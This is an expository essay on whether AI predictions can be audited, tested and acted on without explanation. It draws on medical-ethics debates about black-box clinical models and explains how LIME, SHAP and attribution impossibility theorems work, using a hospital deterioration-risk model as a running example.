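# Whether AI predictions can be examined, tested and acted upon without explanation

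## What it means to audit, test, act on and explain a prediction

In machine learning, a prediction is the output that a model gives for one input. A spam filter's label, a credit risk, a weather forecast and a chatbot's answer are all predictions in this sense, whether or not they concern the future. Courts, banks and hospitals rely on predictions, often when no one can say how the model reached them. Many people think no one should rely on an unexplained prediction. Others think it is enough if people can examine the prediction, check it against the facts and use it to make good decisions, though they disagree among themselves about whether a proven record of reliability is sufficient. Part of the disagreement is about words, since "explain", "audit" and "actionable" each have several meanings.

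### Models, predictions and black boxes

*Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics* (Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler, 2026) defines a model as any fixed function that produces a prediction f_θ(x) from an input x, where θ stands for the parameters, the numbers set during training. By this definition, Newton's law of gravity and a neural network are both models, and they differ mainly in size.

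Early warning scores are meant to help hospital staff notice in time when patients on ordinary wards are getting worse quickly. *Multicenter Development and Prospective Validation of eCARTv5* (Churpek, Carey and colleagues, 2025) describes one such model. It uses 97 inputs, including age, vital signs, laboratory values and nurses' documentation, to predict the probability that a patient will move to intensive care or die within the next 24 hours. The model consists of gradient-boosted trees, a long series of small decision trees whose outputs are added together, each fitted to reduce the errors that the earlier ones left. The software recalculates the prediction whenever a new observation enters the patient's record. It then rescales the probability to a score from 0 to 100, with thresholds at 93 for moderate risk and 97 for high risk.

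Suppose a hospital uses a similar model, but one that reports the probability itself. The model estimates that a woman recovering from surgery has a 12% risk of entering intensive care or dying within 24 hours. The ward calls a doctor when the estimate reaches 10%, so an alert goes out.

*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) defines a black box as a function that is either too complicated for any human to comprehend or proprietary. The hospital's model is a black box in the first sense, because a doctor could read any single tree but nobody can hold the whole sum in mind. If the vendor also keeps the trees secret, the model is a black box in the second sense too, and disclosing the trees would remove only the secrecy. *Early Warning Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence* (Edelson, Churpek and colleagues, 2024) compares three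 proprietary AI scores, including eCARTv5, with three public scores that are not black boxes in either sense. One of the public scores is NEWS2, the standard tool across NHS England, which a nurse can work out by adding up points for the patient's vital signs.

An examiner may have some access to a model even if it is secret. Query access only lets the examiner choose inputs and see the model's outputs. Structural access lets the examiner read the model's weights, gradients (how much the output moves when an input or weight moves slightly) or internal activations. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) calls these black-box and white-box access, and adds "outside-the-box" access to documentation, training data and the developer's own test results. These labels describe what the examiner has access to, not whether anyone understands the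 model. A neural network with published weights allows complete structural access, but it can still be a black box in the sense that no one who examines it understands how it reaches its predictions.

### Explanations and their forms

Here, an explanation is a human-readable account of why a model gave a prediction or how it behaves. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) defines an explanation more generally as an answer to a why-question, and notes that such questions are contrastive, meaning they ask why one thing happened rather than another. The doctor who asks why the patient's prediction is 12% probably wants to know why it has risen from 3% this morning.

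That question can be about the model or the patient, and it is easy to confuse the two. "The figure rose because the recorded breathing rate rose" explains the model, while "She is getting worse because an infection is spreading in her lungs" explains the patient. Rudin points out that "explanation" in this field normally means an understanding of how a model works, not of how the world works. An explanation of the world needs further support, and *Understanding-First AI Engineering* (2026) calls for independent evidence that connects the explanatory model to the phenomenon itself.

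Most accounts of a model are post hoc, meaning that a separate method produces them after the model is trained. In *Position*, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) distinguish these from glass-box models, whose decision logic is explicit by design and small enough for a person to follow.

A feature attribution gives each input a share of the credit for a prediction. If the average patient on the ward has a 3% risk, the woman's extra nine percentage points might divide into five for her breathing rate, three for her low blood pressure and one for everything else. A surrogate is a simpler model that imitates the original, such as a five-line checklist that agrees with the boosted trees on most patients. *Understanding-First AI Engineering* recommends deciding in advance where the two must agree and how much disagreement is acceptable. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking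 in Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) defines a counterfactual explanation as the minimal set of input changes needed to change the prediction. For example, if the woman had been breathing 18 times a minute instead of 26, her risk would have stayed below 10% and no alert would have gone out.

An inherently interpretable model is simple enough for a person to read its computation directly, so it needs no separate explanation. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* calls a strict version of this standard "simulatability", which requires that a person can take the input and the parameters and step through every calculation in reasonable time. NEWS2 meets this requirement. Some designs take a middle position, in which the model is opaque but has checkpoints, or intermediate states that people can read and change before the output appears. The hospital's model might first output "breathing: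 laboured" and then compute the risk from that, so a doctor who saw that the entry was wrong could correct it. Yang (2026) argues for building language models this way in *Generative Interpretability via Scalable Neuro-Symbolic Models*.

An account of internal mechanisms explains what happens inside a neural network. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) describes the field's aim as understanding the computational mechanisms that underlie a network's capabilities. If the hospital used a neural network, such an account might trace how one group of internal units responds to laboured breathing and how that response raises the output. The weights alone are not an explanation, because a reader can learn nothing from several million numbers until someone works out what they do.

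Language models can also write out their reasons, either afterwards, when a user asks for them, or in a chain of thought, the text a model generates before its answer. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) describes the usual view, that a chain of thought sets out the reasons for the answer, and disputes it. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) cautions that written explanations may be plausible yet unrelated to the computation behind the decision.

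Such text may lack faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model computes. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) proposes testing whether people who have seen an explanation are better at guessing the model's output for similar cases than people who have not. Rudin sets a stricter standard, because a surrogate can match nearly all of a model's outputs while using quite different inputs. For example, a checklist based on how many drugs a patient takes might track the hospital's model closely even though the model has no such input. The checklist would help an observer guess the next prediction but would be a false description of how the model computes it.

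### What an auditor, a tester and a decision maker must be able to do

Some definitions assume that acting on a prediction requires an explanation. *From explainability to clinical actionability*, a review of AI in the care of hormone disorders, includes interpretable outputs in its definition of a clinically actionable system. If interpretability requires giving the reasons for a prediction, a black box can never be actionable under this definition, however many patients it helps. To keep the question open, we have to define auditing, testing, acting on and explaining a prediction by what somebody can do with it.

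An audit examines a model and its predictions, which the auditor must be able to record, repeat and probe. Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025), in *Can AI be Auditable?*, describe auditing more broadly, as systematic and independent evaluation against predefined standards. They distinguish auditability from explainability but say that explainability contributes to it. For the ward's 12% prediction, recording means saving the inputs, the model version and the alert threshold in force at the time. Chandrasekaran (2026), in *Auditable Decision Models with Learned Abstention and Real-Time Steering*, proposes a roughly similar record. Repeating means running Tuesday's inputs through the model version used on Tuesday and getting 12% again. Probing means changing an input, such as the patient's recorded sex, and observing the output. Chandrasekaran states explicitly that auditability does not guarantee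 correctness.

A prediction is testable if a feasible observation or check could show it to be wrong. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) uses the related idea of falsifiability, which requires only that a claim be disprovable in principle. A single case can disprove "This X-ray shows a fracture", but not a 12% risk of deterioration, because the woman may go to intensive care or go home and either outcome fits the number. Testing the 12% means checking calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies, across many patients. Of every hundred patients for whom the model outputs 12%, about twelve should deteriorate. For models that output a set or an interval, such as "between two and five more days in hospital", the corresponding measure is coverage, the share of cases in which the set or interval contains the true answer.

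Both measures describe the cases the tester looked at. Distribution shift is a difference between those cases and the ones people later use the model on, as when a hospital tests its model on surgical patients and then uses it in the maternity ward.

A prediction is actionable if using it to guide a decision gives better results than the decision maker would have had without it. Meteorologists have long distinguished this from accuracy. *What is a good forecast?* (Murphy, 1993) calls the match between forecasts and observations "quality" and the benefit decision makers get from using the forecasts "value". For intensive care, *Clinical problem selection for machine learning-based clinical decision support* (Vinnakota, Hodgman and Ehrmann, 2026) requires a definable action that the team can take soon after the prediction and had not already considered or prioritised on clinical judgement alone.

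A ward can have any one of these capacities without the other two. Suppose the vendor logs every input and lets auditors rerun any version of the model, but the output is just "elevated concern", with no event or time limit. An auditor can record, repeat and probe that output, but no outcome could show it to be wrong, and the nurses don't know what to do about it.

Now suppose the output is a precise probability that the patient will need a breathing tube within 48 hours, but the vendor keeps no logs and updates the model without notice. Nobody can rerun yesterday's prediction, though staff can still test the predictions by recording each number and comparing it with what happens. Vinnakota and colleagues imagine an alert like this for a patient who looks well, whose vital signs the team already takes every hour, and for whom more breathing support is not yet justified. The alert may then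 be useless even if the model is nearly perfect, because the team has nothing to do differently.

Predictions can be useful to act on without being audited, tested or explained, though this is a more unusual case. Suppose an alert brings a doctor to the bedside, the doctor starts treatment, and the woman recovers. Suppose also that deaths fall on the wards that use the alerts but not on similar wards that don't. Acting on the predictions is then useful, even if there is no log for an auditor to open. But it remains unclear whether 12% was the right figure for her, because the treatment changed the outcome that would have helped to show this. The comparison between wards tests the policy of using alerts, not the accuracy of the figure. To test the figure, the hospital would also have to run the model somewhere without showing staff its output.

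"Actionable" can also refer to what the person described by a prediction can do. In *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification*, Ustun, Spangher and Liu (2018) call an input actionable if that person can change it, such as income but not age. They define recourse as a person's ability to change the model's decision by changing such inputs. Their hypothetical loan applicant could win approval either by going from five credit cards to three or by cutting a debt of $3,250 to $1,000. These changes need not reflect the main reasons for the refusal, so recourse also differs from explanation. The hospital's prediction can be very useful to the doctor but offer the patient no recourse, since she cannot lower her age or raise her blood pressure at will. A lender's model could instead offer applicants easy recourse but give the lender poor guidance.

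### Three claims about doing without explanation

Someone who says that a prediction needs no explanation may mean any of three things.

The most modest claim is that people need no human-readable account to audit, test or act on a prediction. They may still need something else, up to full structural access to the model. Evidence against the claim would have to show auditors, testers or decision makers failing at a task without a readable account and succeeding with one, while their access to the model stays the same. Showing that explanations help is not enough. If nurses who see a feature attribution make better decisions than nurses who see only the 12%, a plain statement of how often such alerts have been right might have helped them as much. Yang rejects the claim outright for audits, arguing that an audit can identify undesired behaviour only when the intermediate states are in terms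 that humans understand.

A narrower claim is that people need access to the model's internals but no readable account of them. For instance, a program could use the internals of the hospital's model to calculate how strongly each input moves the output, compare that profile with the one on file from the day of approval, and raise an alarm if they differ, without anyone reading either profile. The distinction between access and explanation is slight here, because the same profile on a doctor's screen would be a feature attribution. The claim would be weakened if input-output evidence caught every fault that structural access catches, since the access would then be unnecessary. It would also be weakened if people with full structural access could not use it until someone translated the internals into readable terms.

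The strongest claim is that evidence about inputs and outputs is enough by itself. Two models would count against it if they matched on all the input-output evidence an examiner could gather, but one later did harm and only a look inside could have told them apart. Shakhovska, Izonin and Mitoulis (2026), in *Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification*, construct a pair that is identical on the cases used for certification. How much such a pair weakens the claim depends on how the examiner gathers evidence. An examiner with query access can search for an input on which the models differ, and so can learn more than one who only collects the cases that happen to come up.

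For any given task, the last two claims cannot both be true, and if either is true, so is the modest claim. Showing that input-output evidence is not enough therefore does not show that anyone needs an explanation, because structural access without a readable account might be enough. The answer may also differ by task. The ward might need only outcomes to check the model's calibration, but still need to see its internals to find a fault that someone planted there.

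## The argument that proven reliability is enough

Much of the dispute about unexplained predictions has taken place in medical ethics, because doctors have long used treatments without knowing why they work. Writers who would let a doctor rely on a black box usually argue along these lines:

1. It is reasonable to rely on a method if there is good enough evidence that it works.
2. Validation, which means checking a method's results against the facts, can supply that evidence on its own.
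3. Explanations of how the method works add no comparable evidence.
4. So nobody needs an explanation before relying on the method.

Different writers defend different premises, and some of them would not accept the conclusion. The conclusion follows from the first two premises alone, because if evidence that a method works is all anyone needs, and validation can provide it, then an explanation is optional even if it would add something. The premise that explanations add nothing comparable is a reply to a more cautious opponent, who thinks a careful doctor should gather every useful kind of evidence.

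### Results before reasons

In 2019, the philosopher Alex John London made a well-known case for putting results before explanation. Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard retell it in *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI* to oppose it. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone understood how it worked. They have used lithium to steady patients' moods for half a century, and its mechanism is still uncertain. Patients would have gained nothing if doctors had withheld these drugs until someone could explain them.

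London also distrusts explanations that are accepted before results support them. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy to less aggressive operations for breast cancer, on the theory that removing as much tissue as possible would make the cancer less likely to return. A series of clinical trials eventually showed that the theory was false. London thinks a general rule of turning down accurate models in favour of simpler ones, which he calls "a lethal prejudice", would again harm patients because of a preference that had no evidence behind it.

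Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard reply that an accurate model does not necessarily make patients healthier, because staff have to act on its predictions. Suppose 100 patients in the hospital are about to deteriorate. A black-box model identifies 90, but the staff distrust it and act on only 60% of its alerts, so 54 patients get early treatment. A simple points score identifies only 80, but the staff act on 75% of its alerts because they can see which vital signs raised the score, so 60 patients get early treatment, six more than with the more accurate model.

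These numbers are invented, and Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard claim only that such a reversal can happen "in some cases". They cite research on algorithm aversion, people's tendency to reject an algorithm's advice even after seeing it perform well. This tendency is stronger when the algorithm seems opaque. But they report no trial in which patients' health was better with a readable model than with a more accurate black box. A record of how often past alerts were right might also persuade the staff to trust new ones.

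Still, the objection shows that "works" is ambiguous. It can refer to what Murphy calls the quality of predictions or to their value. The premise about reliance is plausible as a guide to action only if "works" refers to value. London's standard is closer to requiring value than his critics suggest, since he asks for prospective trials that compare a model with usual care and measure outcomes that matter to patients.

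A doctor can have good reason to believe a prediction and still not know what to do about it. In *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, Durán and Jongsma (2021) imagine an algorithm that detects a raised risk of sepsis, a life-threatening infection, in a premature baby. Some doctors would give antibiotics at once to be safe. Others would think it safer to wait for symptoms, because antibiotics have side effects. Both groups may be justified in believing the prediction. Durán and Jongsma conclude that a reliable model can justify a doctor's belief but not, by itself, the treatment. Explaining how the model computed its prediction would not settle the matter either, because the doctors disagree about which risk is worse.

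### Whether validation can supply the evidence

Durán and Jongsma call their view computational reliabilism. It holds that a doctor is justified in believing a model's results if a reliable process produced them, meaning one that gives trustworthy results most of the time. Durán and Jongsma list four kinds of evidence that a process is reliable, none of which requires anyone to follow the computation. Developers can compare the results with known solutions and experimental data. They can test the process's robustness by checking whether a result depends on some artificial feature of the model. They can also look at the past successes and failures of similar methods, and ask experts to judge the system.

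The paper is not entirely consistent, because one passage calls transparency "necessary, although not sufficient" for establishing reliability. Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021) pointed out the conflict in *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*. Durán and Jongsma (2021) then wrote in *Response to our reviewers* that reliabilism is a genuine alternative to transparency, and that their list of evidence for reliability could also include items such as measures of a model's uncertainty.

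A more formal defence comes from Shen (2022), in *Trust in AI*. Shen starts from the observation that trust means little until someone says what the model is trusted to do. A "trust contract" specifies the cases on which people will use the model, the tasks it must perform on them, and what counts as success. The degree of trust is then a conditional probability,

P(S = 1 | B),

where S equals 1 if the model fulfils the contract and B is the available evidence about its behaviour. For the hospital, the contract might cover adult surgical patients over the next year and require that the stated risks match the observed frequencies to within two percentage points.

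Shen argues that being able to run a model at will is sufficient for judging whether to trust it, because anyone who can do so can try it on any data and any task. This is the strongest of the three claims about doing without explanation, since it requires only query access. Shen also holds that reading a model's internals is not enough when the model or the task is complex. Programmers test even code they have proved correct, and a theoretical argument that a drug should work does not replace a trial.

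As well as query access, the argument requires cases with known outcomes, drawn from patients like those the hospital will treat next, because running the hospital's model on a patient's record doesn't reveal what happened to the patient. Shen acknowledges that when such cases are missing, the examiner has to infer the model's behaviour from substitutes, and that the effort can be enormous even with full query access. Shen also requires a contract that a computer could check, which is hard to write for some demands. Researchers have defined fairness, for example, in dozens of ways, some of which contradict each other. Shakhovska and colleagues' pair of models is a reminder that, even with a precise contract and plenty of cases, two models can agree on every case tested and differ elsewhere.

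The difficulty gets worse over time. Véliz and colleagues describe an algorithm that judges how serious a patient's cancer is. Some patients live near a toxic factory, so when a scan is ambiguous the algorithm rightly counts their postcode as evidence of a dangerous tumour. Five years later the factory has closed and the extra risk has gone, but the algorithm is still biased towards the serious diagnosis, and surgeons remove tumours that would never have caused harm. The hospital's records would not reveal the mistake, because they would show only that the patients had surgery and survived, just as they would if the surgery had saved them. Véliz and colleagues argue that only randomised trials, and not the evidence Durán and Jongsma rely on, can uncover this kind of overtreatment.

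A randomised trial is a form of validation, so this does not refute the premise about validation. But the premise now requires much more than a good score on stored records.

### How far a model resembles a drug

Randomised trials also allow doctors to use a drug whose mechanism they don't know. Researchers assign patients by chance to the drug or an alternative, so on average the two groups differ only in what they receive. If more patients recover in the group taking the drug, the drug is probably the cause, whatever its chemistry. The finding is a good guide to how the next patient will respond as long as the drug, the patients and the way doctors use it stay much the same.

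Véliz and colleagues point out that aspirin's mechanism is constant, while many algorithms change as they receive new information. This is the easiest difference between drugs and algorithms to remove, because a hospital can insist on a frozen version of the model. A frozen model is in one respect steadier than a drug. If its random settings are also fixed, it gives the same output for the same input every time, whereas two patients may respond differently to the same tablet. If the vendor updates the model, the old trial is evidence about the new version only once someone has shown that the two versions behave alike.

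A model's inputs can change even when the model itself does not. Drugs have this problem too, since many bacteria have become resistant to penicillin although its molecule has stayed the same. A model is more vulnerable to such changes because a new laboratory machine or a new way of recording breathing rates can alter its inputs overnight. Reliability also varies from place to place. Durán and Jongsma mention Watson for Oncology, IBM's system for recommending cancer treatments, which was not equally reliable at Memorial Sloan Kettering in New York and at the Rigshospitalet in Copenhagen.

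Users also matter more for a prediction than for a tablet, which acts on the body largely regardless of what the prescriber thinks of it. A prediction has no effect until somebody reads it and responds, so a trial of the ward's alerts tests the model together with the 10% threshold, the staff's training and the number of doctors available to answer. A hospital with half as many doctors on duty could buy the same model and get little benefit from it.

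Finally, people design models, whereas the way aspirin works is a fact of nature. Véliz and colleagues worry that a model recommending chemotherapy may contain a judgement about how much pain an extra month of life is worth, which neither doctor nor patient could see or question. Durán and Jongsma blame this problem on the lack of choice, and think the system should offer a ranked list of treatments with their risks for the doctor to discuss with the patient. That would help if the designers' values affected only the ranking, but it would not reveal a treatment they had left off the list. Doctors could not choose a version of aspirin whose workings they understood, but a hospital may be able to buy a readable model that performs just as well.

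The analogy therefore supports acting on an unexplained prediction when a trial has tested the same version of the model, for the same use, in a similar setting. It does not support acting on predictions from a model that has only scored well on stored data, which is more like a drug that has only done well in the laboratory. London notes that about nine in ten drugs that enter development are never approved.

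One round of validation is not enough if a model's inputs, users and versions keep changing. In *Beyond Explainability*, Ken-Dror Feldman and Benoliel (2025) propose that regulators make validation a central requirement before and after a model goes into use. Independent bodies would evaluate high-risk systems, and public money would pay for standard datasets and computing power so that smaller companies could afford the tests. Developers would be liable for failures, which would give them a reason to test thoroughly even if they could not explain the model.

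One proposal sorts AI systems by whether they are valid and whether they are explainable. A system that is explainable but not yet validated belongs in a regulatory sandbox, a controlled setting where developers can test it under lighter rules. A system that is valid but not explainable may go into use with safeguards such as liability rules and documentation. A system that is neither may have to be banned. The scheme would restrict a model that explains its reasoning clearly but is often wrong, whereas a rule that required only explanations would allow it.

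Ken-Dror Feldman and Benoliel only partly support the argument, though. They want validation in addition to explanation, and would require developers to invest in explanation wherever the cost is reasonable and the benefit significant. They also leave open how far anyone can assess validity in systems that keep changing, and the drug analogy is weakest for those systems.

### What an explanation could add

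The philosopher Maya Krishnan has questioned whether interpretability should be a goal at all. According to Pedeferri (2021), Krishnan argues in *Against Interpretability* that people want it as a means to other goals, such as fairness, and should pursue those goals by whatever means work best. Krishnan also distinguishes the causes of an answer from its justification. Someone who asks a colleague to justify an answer does not want to hear which neurons fired, and tracing a signal through an artificial network may be just as irrelevant.

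*In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2025) lists three problems that Krishnan identifies with opaque models: doctors may be unable to justify accepting a result, to detect discrimination, or to settle a disagreement with the model. The first two have fairly clear solutions that don't require explanation. A track record can justify accepting a result, and comparing error rates between groups can reveal some kinds of discrimination. Disagreement is harder to settle, because if a model is right 90% of the time and a doctor thinks it is wrong about a particular patient, the doctor can't tell from the track record whether that patient is among the other 10%.

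Some critics think that post hoc explanations are worse than unnecessary. Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring report that Babic and colleagues (2021) called them "fool's gold", because they rationalise the output and leave the user with a false sense of understanding. Durán and Jongsma add a regress argument. If a second program explains how the first one works, the doctor needs a reason to believe the second, which may be just as opaque, and a third program would raise the same problem. The regress is a serious difficulty for untested post hoc methods, but checking their explanations against the model's behaviour could stop it. It does not arise for an inherently interpretable model, which needs no second program.

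Rudin accepts much of this criticism of post hoc explanations but draws the opposite conclusion, that people should build readable models in the first place. Rudin rejects many researchers' assumption that such models are less accurate, at least for structured data with meaningful features, such as a person's age or number of past offences. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms' performance on a fixed dataset differed by at most 1%. The large gains came from reading the models' results, which led the team to correct problems in the data and drop false assumptions about how the data had arisen. The most accurate models the team eventually found were small and had meaningful inputs.

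Rudin's best-known example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use in bail and parole decisions. It uses more than 130 factors. If clerks make a mistake in 1% of entries, the chance that a 130-entry form contains at least one is 1 − 0.99¹³⁰, or about 73%. Yet on data from Broward County, Florida, a model with three rules predicted arrests about as accurately as COMPAS. The simpler model predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and for anyone with more than three.

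The COMPAS comparison proves less about complexity than it seems to, because Rudin says COMPAS would probably be readable if its makers published it. The comparison does show that courts gain no accuracy from the secrecy. It also relies on validation, since only a test on the same data could show that the three rules perform as well as COMPAS. The grid project is better evidence against the premise that explanations add nothing comparable, because its readable models helped people find errors that comparing accuracy scores had not revealed.

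Rudin proposes that, for certain high-stakes decisions, nobody should deploy a black box if an equally accurate interpretable model exists. A weaker version would require organisations that introduce a black box to report how accurate the interpretable alternatives are. Both versions are compatible with the view that proven reliability is enough. If two models perform equally well, patients are no worse off with the interpretable one. If no interpretable model performs as well, even the stronger version allows the black box.

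A test on past data can confirm a dangerous pattern. In 2015 Rich Caruana and colleagues discussed a neural network that predicted deaths from pneumonia and rated patients with asthma as safer than average. This matched the records, because hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, where the extra treatment kept more of them alive. A hospital that used the predictions to decide whom to send home would have put patients with asthma in danger. More testing on the same records would only have confirmed the pattern, but someone reading a simple model could have seen that it counted asthma as lowering the risk and asked why.

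London replies that the hospital should use a model only for decisions on which it has been validated, and nobody had validated this one for sending people home. That is correct, but a trial of the wrong policy might have revealed the danger by harming patients. Reading the model can reveal it without that harm. An examiner could also enter the same patient twice, with and without asthma, and see that the predicted risk is lower with asthma. This test requires no account of the computation, but the examiner has to think of checking asthma, whereas a short readable model lists asthma among its factors. Shen also counts a finding about which features a model uses as one kind of evidence about its behaviour. The premise that explanations add no comparable evidence is therefore false as a general rule.

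The remaining case for explanation concerns the treating doctor. Lim, Schaefer and Savulescu (2025), in *Critical Engagement*, describe a doctor who favours one treatment while a very accurate black box recommends another. She can follow her own judgement, knowing that this is probably worse for the patient, or defer against her own convictions without learning where she went wrong. If the model were transparent, she might see that its recommendation depended partly on the patient's ethnicity. She could then investigate, find a genetic risk she had overlooked, and remember it for the next patient.

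The benefit to patients depends on whether explanations help doctors overrule the model at the right times. Suppose the model is right about 90 patients in 100 and the doctor about 80. She gets 90 right if she always defers to the model. To do better, she must correct more errors than she introduces by overruling correct predictions. Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring cite an experiment in which radiologists did roughly this. They were 4.7 percentage points more accurate at finding lung lesions when the system highlighted the parts of the X-ray that had influenced it than when it gave only its output. The highlights could be useful without exactly reproducing the model's computation, much as a simplified scientific model can be useful although it is literally false.

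Other studies have found that explanations have no benefit or do harm. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* cites a 2023 study by Vered and colleagues as evidence that explanations can increase uncritical reliance on a model, while *Critical Engagement* cites the same study as evidence that they can reduce it. It is also unclear whether doctors want an account of the model. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) follows a team that gave clinicians a system's estimates of the risk of cerebral palsy without any explanation, to see what they would ask for. The developers expected them to ask for technical explanations of how the system worked, but the clinicians wanted to compare the prediction with their own judgement. When the system later marked the last 30 seconds of a recording as higher risk, they went straight to that part and looked for themselves.

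Even a faithful explanation can be hard to use. Lim and colleagues discuss a model that recommends palliative care partly because the patient plays badminton, which might be a sign of an active life or an accident of the data. They doubt that a language model should fill the gap by writing persuasive justifications, because a system that can produce them for any recommendation will also produce them for bad ones. They also accept that in an emergency, taking time to weigh reasons may do more harm than good. They conclude that transparency is one reason to prefer a model, but that greater accuracy can outweigh it, and they explicitly deny having shown that transparency is necessary.

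Grote argues in *The Allure of Simplicity* that opacity is a problem to the extent that it may prevent models from working in new settings or worsen the decisions clinicians and machines make together. On that view, much of the argument depends on empirical facts. The premise that evidence of success justifies reliance holds if success means better results in use. Validation's ability to provide that evidence depends on how well tests predict a model's behaviour on later patients, and on whether auditors can find hidden faults using records and queries. Doctors lose something without explanations if they make worse decisions with only a prediction and its track record than with an explanation as well.

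## What explanation methods show about a model and do for its users

How much a doctor loses by working without explanations depends on what she could have learned from them. The best-known methods for models like the hospital's are LIME and SHAP, which both produce feature attributions. In their general form, both need only query access, because they run the model on altered versions of a case and record how the output changes. Anyone who can query the model could collect the same evidence without LIME or SHAP. The methods add a summary of that evidence, so their value depends on which questions a doctor can answer with it.

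### How LIME and SHAP work

Marco Ribeiro and colleagues introduced LIME, or Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, in 2016. It builds a surrogate that imitates the model only in the neighbourhood of one case. Delaunay (2026), in *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?*, sets out the version for text. A program makes many copies of the text, deletes some of the words from each and runs the model on all of them. Let zᵢ be 1 if a copy keeps word i and 0 if it does not, and let v(z) be the model's output for that copy. LIME then chooses a constant φ₀ and a weight φᵢ for each word so as to minimise

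Σ π(z) · (v(z) − φ₀ − Σ φᵢzᵢ)² + α · Σ φᵢ²

The first sum runs over the copies. The factor π(z) makes copies that resemble the original count for more, and the last term discourages large weights. The result is a linear formula in which each word's weight is its attribution. For a table of numbers, such as a patient's vital signs, the program alters the numbers instead of deleting words.

SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), which Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced in 2017, takes its rule from game theory. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley had worked out how to divide a group's winnings among players who contributed to them jointly. In SHAP the players are the inputs, and the winnings are the difference between the model's output for the case and its output for a baseline, such as an average patient. Imagine turning the baseline patient into the real one by switching over one input at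 a time, and noting how far each switch moves the output. The answer depends on the order of the switches, so SHAP averages over every possible order. For input i this gives

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here n is the number of inputs, and the sum runs over every set S of inputs that leaves out i. The value v(S) is the model's output when the inputs in S have their real values and the others have their baseline values. The fraction is the share of orderings of the inputs in which exactly those in S come before i. The attributions always add up to the difference between the model's output and the baseline. For the woman on the ward, that difference was nine percentage points, divided into five, three and one.

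A model with 97 inputs, like eCARTv5, has about 10²⁹ such sets, so programs either use shortcuts for particular kinds of model or estimate the Shapley values from a sample. KernelSHAP, the general-purpose version, runs the same regression as LIME but drops the penalty on large weights and uses a different π(z), which makes the weights come out as Shapley values.

A model with two inputs can show how Shapley values assign credit. The model outputs 1 if either input is 1, and 0 otherwise. The output to explain is the one for inputs (1,1), compared with a baseline of (0,0). If the first input switches from 0 to 1 before the second, the output rises from 0 to 1 and the first input gets all the credit. If it switches after the second, the output is already 1 and it gets none. Its Shapley value is the average over these two orders, ½ × (1 − 0) + ½ × (1 − 1) = 0.5, and the second input also gets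 0.5.

Querying the model once per input shows that changing either input alone leaves the output at 1, since the model returns 1 for both (0,1) and (1,0). Someone who reads "0.5 and 0.5" may wrongly expect the output to fall if either input changes.

A second model outputs 1 only if both inputs are 1. Whichever input switches second gets all the credit, so each again gets 0.5. The two models have the same attributions for this case, but changing either input alone drops the output to 0 only in the second model.

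LIME's result for the first model depends on its settings. If all four combinations of inputs count equally, the best linear formula is 0.25 + 0.5x₁ + 0.5x₂, and each input gets 0.5. If the combination (0,0) gets almost no weight because it is too far from the case, the output is 1 for nearly all the combinations that count, and each input gets roughly 0. Both figures are valid, but they measure different things. The first is a reasonable way to split the difference from the baseline, and the second is the effect of changing one input. A reader who confuses the two will misinterpret the result.

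### What attributions cannot settle

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022; published in PNAS in 2024) proves that the problem extends to every attribution method that is both complete and linear. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output over the baseline. It is linear if, whenever a model adds up separate functions of its inputs, each input's attribution depends only on that input's function. SHAP has both properties, and so does Integrated Gradients, a popular method for neural networks that adds up the model's gradients along a straight path from the baseline to the case.

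The theorem concerns how a model behaves near a case, for instance whether raising an input slightly would raise or lower the output. It assumes that the input can vary within some interval around its present value and that the baseline includes values outside that interval. It also assumes that the class of possible models contains many functions made of straight pieces, as the class of neural networks of ordinary size does.

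Bilodeau and colleagues treat the user's problem as a choice between two hypotheses, such as "rising" and "falling". Specificity is the chance that the user accepts "rising" when it is true, and sensitivity is the chance that she rejects it when "falling" is true, each in the worst case over all the models that fit. A user who ignores the model and rejects "rising" with probability q has a specificity of 1 − q and a sensitivity of q, which sum to 1. The theorem implies that no way of interpreting a complete and linear attribution can guarantee a sum above 1.

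To see why, suppose a model predicts risk from breathing rate alone, giving 3% at the baseline of 16 breaths a minute and 12% at the woman's 26. Completeness requires an attribution of nine percentage points, whatever the model predicts between those rates. The risk could climb steadily and still be rising at 26, or, in another model, it could peak at 15% when the rate is 23 and be falling by 26. Because the attribution is the same, the user must reject "rising" with the same probability q for both models, so she can do no better than the person who guessed.

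A positive attribution therefore does not imply that raising the input would raise the output, and an attribution of zero does not imply that the input has no effect. Bilodeau and colleagues cite research on eligibility rules for clinical trials in which researchers inferred from Shapley values near zero that some rules had no effect on the trial's survival comparison.

The proof is about the worst case, so the usual reading could still be right for a particular user's model. Bilodeau and colleagues respond partly with experiments on eight standard datasets, in which complete and linear methods also did poorly on average. They exempt linear models, and for very small changes they recommend the plain gradient. For most models and questions, though, they recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then running the model repeatedly to find out. To learn whether the woman's risk would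 fall with her breathing rate, the hospital can enter rates of 25, 24 and 23 and read the results.

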